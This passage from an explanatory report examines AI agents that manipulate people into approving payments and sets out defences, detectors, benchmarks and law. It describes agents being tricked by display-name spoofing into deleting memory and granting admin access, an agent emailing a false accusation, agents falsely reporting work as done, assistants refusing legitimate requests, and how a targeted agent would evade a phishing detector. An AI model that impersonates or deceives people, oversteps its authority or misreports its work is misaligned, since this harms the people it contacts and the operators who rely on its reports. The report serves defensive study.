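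Requiring two approvals takes more staff time and delays payments to honest suppliers, so companies usually require them only above a certain limit. An agent could stay under a limit of 10,000 euros by splitting its invoice into five parts, so the limit should apply to the total a supplier has recently requested.

### Less public detail

A company can remove its organisation chart and the names of people who approve payments from its website. This can make tailored requests harder to write. In the German phishing trial, the models had no details to use for employees without public information, although the trial did not test the effect of removing such information.

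Publishing less about its staff would also make it harder for customers and journalists to reach the right person at the company, and the company cannot remove what employees publish about themselves. It would not have stopped the agent in the invoice case either, which learned about Ruth from the supplier's own correspondence. The most sensible step is probably to avoid publishing both who can approve payments and who reports to whom, because few outsiders need both.

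### Detecting the email

Ho and colleagues studied phishing from hijacked work accounts and built a detector for it. The detector checks how many people an email goes to and whether anyone in the organisation has recently written to a similar group. It also looks for about 150 words and phrases common in phishing, and for links to rarely visited websites. A machine learning model trained on earlier attacks and ordinary emails uses these signals to classify each email as phishing or not.

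In a test on 87 million emails, the detector found 96 of 110 known incidents (87%), including 49 that nobody had reported. It raised just over 300 false alarms, or fewer than four per million emails. Phishing is so rare that this still meant about three false alarms for every real incident, but 82 of the 92 organisations had ten or fewer in four months, which a security team could easily check.

The detector would be much less useful against an agent that writes only to Ruth. It relied most on rare websites and the number of recipients, because 95% of the hijacked accounts in the training data had written to at least 25 people. An ordinary-looking email to one person, without a link, would give it almost nothing to detect. It also examined only email sent from employees' accounts, so it would miss a message from the supplier.

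Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their data may leave out attacks on a few carefully chosen people. The 87% detection rate covers only incidents that somebody reported or a detector found. If another 110 such attacks had gone unnoticed, the true rate would have been about 44%.

One proposal is that future detectors could look for unusual searches inside an account, which may indicate that an intruder is choosing targets. This would catch the agent while it was still working out who trusts whom. But if the user has an AI assistant that legitimately searches the mailbox all day, the intruder's searches would look normal.

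### Assistants that handle messages for their users

If Ruth's AI assistant dealt with invoices, the agent would have to persuade the assistant. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well assistants protect users from this kind of persuasion, with 11 models acting as personal assistants in simulated payment, work and social apps. Another model played an attacker who posed as someone the user trusted and tried to get money or confidential information through conversation.

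In the 160 Chinese tasks, attack success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against the small model Qwen3-8B. The English range, which excludes GPT-6, was 38.8% to 94.4%. Work-related attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English, so a good result in one language is weak evidence of a good result in another.

The assistants could check the attacker's claims by contacting the user's family or looking up facts in the apps, but on average they verified only about 15% of those that needed checking, and no model reached 32%. Attacks succeeded much more often in the harder tasks, where no channel for checking was available. He and colleagues conclude that open channels are the main defence. But the attackers in those tasks also knew much more about the user, so the lack of channels may explain only part of the increase. In the hardest tasks, an accomplice answered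 the assistant's enquiries and confirmed the attacker's story. If Bakker were misled, he would also confirm a false story to Ruth, though in good faith.

Instructions to be careful protected some models but increased other errors. They cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, which is a single task. But GPT-5.4 had already refused 45% of legitimate requests from real contacts, and with the instructions it refused 55%. An assistant like that would protect Ruth from the false invoice but leave many real ones unpaid. The same instructions cut the rate against GLM-5 from 61.8% to 36.9%, but the number of times it falsely claimed to have done something rose from 187 to 221. One assistant wrote that it had called the police when it had not used any tool.

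Training seems to offer a better balance. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B against an attacker that kept devising new tasks, which lowered the attacks' success rate from 84.3% to 38.8%. The trained model refused only 5% of legitimate requests and usually checked before acting on the rest. It still fell for more than a third of the attacks, so it should not approve large payments alone.

An assistant also has to know whose instructions it is following. In February 2026, for the paper *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave several OpenClaw agents email accounts and access to the chat platform Discord, and 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead them. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already talked, the agent noticed that the account's permanent user number didn't match the owner's and refused.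 In a new private channel, it accepted the name as proof of identity, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access.

A researcher later used the same trick to tell the agent about an invented emergency, and the agent emailed a false accusation against a named person to its whole contact list. This is a crude form of trust transfer. The agent believed the message because it used the owner's name, and the agent's contacts then received the accusation from a source they knew.

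Two other agents rejected an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's Discord account. The email was a test, so they were right, but they had checked by asking that same Discord account. A thief using the account would also have told them that nothing was wrong. Ruth would make the same mistake if she replied to a suspicious email to ask whether it was genuine.

Shapira and colleagues collected examples of agents failing but did not measure how often they fail. They also gave the agents unusually broad permissions and ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people talk to them. They suggest giving each agent its owner's permanent user number, which would stop the display-name trick on Discord but not on services without such a number.

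### Limits on agents that make requests

Operators can also restrict the agent that writes to Ruth. An assistant needs addresses and free times to arrange a meeting, but not years of Ruth's replies to Bakker. An operator could give it the current conversation and let it read older messages only for tasks that need them. The limit would have to be strict, because in the Enron simulation five earlier emails helped the attacker as much as twenty did.

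Strict limits make an assistant less useful, because it could no longer find last year's contract or notice that Bakker had forgotten to answer Ruth. Knowing who trusts whom also has honest uses, such as finding a colleague who can introduce a new supplier. It is probably better to let an assistant use this knowledge for its user but restrict the requests it can send to others.

One such restriction is to require human approval before an agent contacts an outsider for the first time. In *Agents of Chaos*, this would have given the agent's owner a chance to stop any messages to strangers. It would interrupt ordinary work only occasionally. If an assistant sends 50 emails a day and three go to new people, its user has to approve three messages.

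This rule would not cover the message to Ruth if the supplier already corresponds with her, so it should also apply to requests for money, access or confidential information, and to any message that mentions someone else's support. The person approving the message to Ruth could then ask to see where Bakker gave his support. Approval works best when the agent has gone beyond what its operator wants. A supplier that cares only about getting paid might approve the message anyway, and a busy one might approve it without reading it.

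Agents can also disclose that they are AI, though criminals' agents won't. Disclosure rules out impersonating Bakker, but it doesn't tell Ruth whether he supports the payment. The iLands agents said they were AI, and the recipients still had to deal with the flood of emails.

Logs of whom an agent contacted and why would help an operator notice patterns, such as the agent always sending invoices to the person who asks the fewest questions. The email system should keep these logs, because agents' own accounts are unreliable. Shapira and colleagues saw agents report tasks as complete when they were not, and the maintainer experiment showed that an agent's stated views can differ from what it does. A list of the messages the agent opened before it chose Ruth would be better evidence than its explanation. The logs would contain sensitive information about who trusts whom, so operators would have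 to protect them and delete them after a time.

### Law and company policy

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The techniques must also cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could well cover an agent that impersonated Bakker to collect payment on a large false invoice, but the harm would be much harder to show if the customer really owed the money.

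Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. Ruth's deference to a director probably isn't due to any of these, so choosing her for that reason would not break this rule. Article 50 requires developers to make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system know it is one, unless this is obvious.

Data protection law applies earlier, when the agent works out whom Ruth trusts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. An estimate of how often Ruth questions Bakker seems to fit that definition. The supplier would need a legal basis for it, such as a legitimate interest that Ruth's own interests do not override. It would generally have to tell her about the profiling, and she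 could object. A supplier that told Ruth it had profiled her as unlikely to question Bakker would lose most of the advantage of choosing her. But she is unlikely to find out unless the supplier tells her, and criminals will ignore the law.

The leading laboratories treat manipulation differently in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm on a large scale. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks and left it to its usage rules and its guidelines for model behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concentrated on weapons and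 automated AI research and set no threshold for persuasion.

All three companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. This risk includes manipulating people who make high-stakes decisions, so the code could cover an agent that seeks out the right official to persuade as well as one that addresses millions of people.

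A single payment approved by Ruth falls far below any of these thresholds. The companies' usage rules, which forbid fraud and impersonation, are more relevant. But these rules bind the customer, and the supplier in the invoice case never asked its agent to deceive anyone. Whether the agent invents Bakker's support therefore depends on how its developer trained it and what its operator allows it to send.
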